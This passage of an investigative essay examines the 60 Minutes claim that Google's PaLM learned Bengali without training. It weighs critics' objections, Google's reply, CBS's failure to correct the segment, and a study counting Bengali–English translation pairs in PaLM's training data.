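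Several news outlets confused the speakers. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* and The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* both printed Pelley's sentence as a quotation from Pichai. Quartz credited the claim to Manyika, as did Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), though it also reported that experts had denied the story. The clip later went viral again. A summary by the broadcaster Digi 24, on the news aggregator Ground News, again attributes the claim to Pichai, but in the weak version, in which nobody had explicitly trained the model to translate.

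A smaller problem with Manyika's own statement is that it made the Bengali result sound new. He said that "now, all of a sudden" Google had a research effort aiming at a thousand languages, but Pichai had demonstrated that result on stage eleven months earlier.

### The objections

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out on Twitter that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News gave the share as 0.026%, which is small but still comes to about 200 million of the 780 billion tokens in the training data. The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million Bengali tokens, citing the paper's datasheet. The two figures match if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5% of the data.

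Fox News, reporting on the same thread by Mitchell, printed .006%. That would be about 47 million tokens, a quarter of the datasheet's number, so BuzzFeed's percentage is the better figure.

Mitchell explained the demonstration by saying that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when prompted in Bengali. She called the segment disinformation, though according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) she also suspected that Google's executives did not understand the system and had an incentive not to.

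Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that Manyika's claim was "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated". She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it, and complained that Manyika had ignored or hidden the Bengali text in the training data. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes her blog post on the subject, where she wrote that if you "create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising.

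The following month, Briakou and colleagues published results from a test in which PaLM translated 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia. They scored the translations on chrF, a 100-point measure of how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a human one. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 47.2 for Bengali and 70.7 for French. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the Bengali result clearly falls short of "all of Bengali".

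The same tests support Mitchell's account of prompting. When the prompt had no examples and labelled the two languages in English, PaLM scored 27.8 for Bengali, and about a third of its output wasn't in Bengali. When the researchers instead wrote each language's name in that language, still with no examples, the score rose to 43.5. A model can't learn a language from its name, so PaLM could already write Bengali, and the better prompt mostly made clear which language to write in. This may also be why a little prompting looked to Manyika like sudden learning.

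### Google's reply and CBS's silence

Jason Post, a Google spokesman, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali. Google had trained PaLM on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, answer questions, or do both at once. Post said the model had learned these abilities "on its own".

This accurately describes what Google's executives had said on air. But viewers could not have known that the company's position differed from Pelley's, and I found no record in sources from that week of Google trying to correct him before reporters asked. Neither The Daily Beast nor Fox News got an answer from the company.

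CBS does not seem to have corrected the segment. It did not reply to BuzzFeed News on the record, but a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM and not Bard, the Google chatbot featured in the rest of the report. CBS's online transcript still contained Pelley's sentence in May 2024. In an editor's note, CBS explained only that it had edited the text to match the video.

*60 Minutes* also posted the clip on Twitter, claiming that the program spoke a language "it was never trained to know". By 18 April a reader had drafted a correction under Twitter's fact-checking scheme. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves the correction and one participant's rating of it as helpful. CBS ran the Google report again in July, according to CBS News' *The Revolution; Nicolas Cage* (2023). The listing for that broadcast doesn't mention Bengali, so it's unclear whether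 CBS kept the passage.

In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024, Mitchell (2024) still cited the segment as an example of how media and corporate communications had misled the public. She rejected the claim that an AI system could translate English to Bengali without ever having seen Bengali, writing, "This is simply not so."

### The translations in PaLM's training data

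In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues published their search of PaLM's training data. They wanted to know how PaLM had learned to translate, since nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. Their answer is directly relevant to what Pichai had said in 2022.

They first ran a program that guesses the language of each token. They counted a passage as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from another language. They then split the bilingual passages into sentences and used a second model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings, whatever their language. If an English sentence and, say, a Bengali one from the same passage had similar enough lists and passed some further checks, the researchers counted them as a translation pair. One check was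 that neither sentence could be more than twice as long as the other.

They found over 30 million translation pairs across the 44 languages. A few of the counts are below.

| Language | Passages only in that language | Passages mixed with English | Passages with a translation pair | Translation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 109,994,921 | 6,743,637 | 1,929,032 | 6,618,381 |
| Persian | 8,106,752 | 145,498 | 31,685 | 79,731 |
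| Bengali | 826,933 | 64,012 | 16,138 | 43,046 |

The figure of 43,046 is an estimate, because the method makes mistakes. The researchers found errors in only 5 of the 100 English–French passages they read, but they did no such check for Bengali and expected the tools to be less reliable for languages with little text. Even so, all 43,046 pairs would have to be mistakes for PaLM to have "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Pichai's statement was almost certainly false, though he made it a year before anyone published a count.

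How much the translation pairs contributed to PaLM's Bengali is unknown, because nobody retrained the full model without them. Removing the pairs from the training data of two small versions of PaLM hurt the larger one less, but the clearest results came from languages with far more text than Bengali. Bengali was in a group of 29 languages with the least text. When translating from those languages into English with five examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 6.6 BLEU points if it had been trained with the pairs and 5.0 if it had not. The 1-billion-parameter model scored below 1 either way.

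Ordinary text in other languages seems to have mattered more than the translation pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model had a chrF score of 8.8 when translating from English into the same 29 languages. Removing the pairs from its training data lowered the score only to 8.3, while removing nearly all the non-English text lowered it to 2.2.

That last model is also a rough test of the strong version, since its training data was all English except for what the language filters missed. It could still translate French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, scoring an average of 17.3 BLEU points with no examples, compared with 24.0 for the model trained on the full data. But it managed this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which share many words and spellings with English. Bengali has its own script, and Persian uses a form of the Arabic script. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT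 researcher quoted by The Daily Beast, had allowed for this kind of exception, saying that a model could respond in Bengali only if it had trained on Bengali or an overlapping language such as Assamese.

Google's reply is more consistent with the study than Pichai's statement is. Post did not repeat the claim about parallel sentences, and nobody at Google had chosen the text in order to teach translation. His distinction between sentence completion and translation is less convincing. If a web page gives a sentence in English and then in Bengali, a model learning to predict the second version from the first is being trained to translate, whatever its developers intended. Similarly, pages on which an answer follows a question train it to answer questions. In her testimony, Mitchell described this as a general feature of such systems, because collecting so much text incidentally brings in examples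 of many tasks.

So "on its own" overstates what PaLM did, but Post had reason to be impressed. Briakou and colleagues trained a conventional French–English translation system on about 41 million translation pairs from a standard collection, almost a thousand times as many as they found for Bengali in PaLM's data. PaLM must have learned much of its Bengali from ordinary Bengali text, and it could also use cross-lingual transfer to answer a question about pizza in New York.

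### Bengali and Persian

If the Persian example came from Wei and colleagues' survey, both stories are about PaLM. In both cases, the prompt included two worked examples in the relevant language. PaLM's training data contained about ten times as many passages in Persian as in Bengali, so if either result was surprising, it should have been the Bengali one.

Post's defence and Raskin's original sentence both make the weak version of the claim. They differ only on whether the models were trained to answer questions in English. Raskin said that developers had trained them to do so, whereas Post said that Google hadn't trained PaLM to answer questions at all.

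A national broadcaster stated the strong version of the Bengali story outright, and within two days Mitchell had answered it using Google's own paper. The strong version of the Persian story developed gradually, as people shortened and retold what Raskin had said. Critics had no single broadcast to challenge, and Raskin had not named a model whose training data they could look up.
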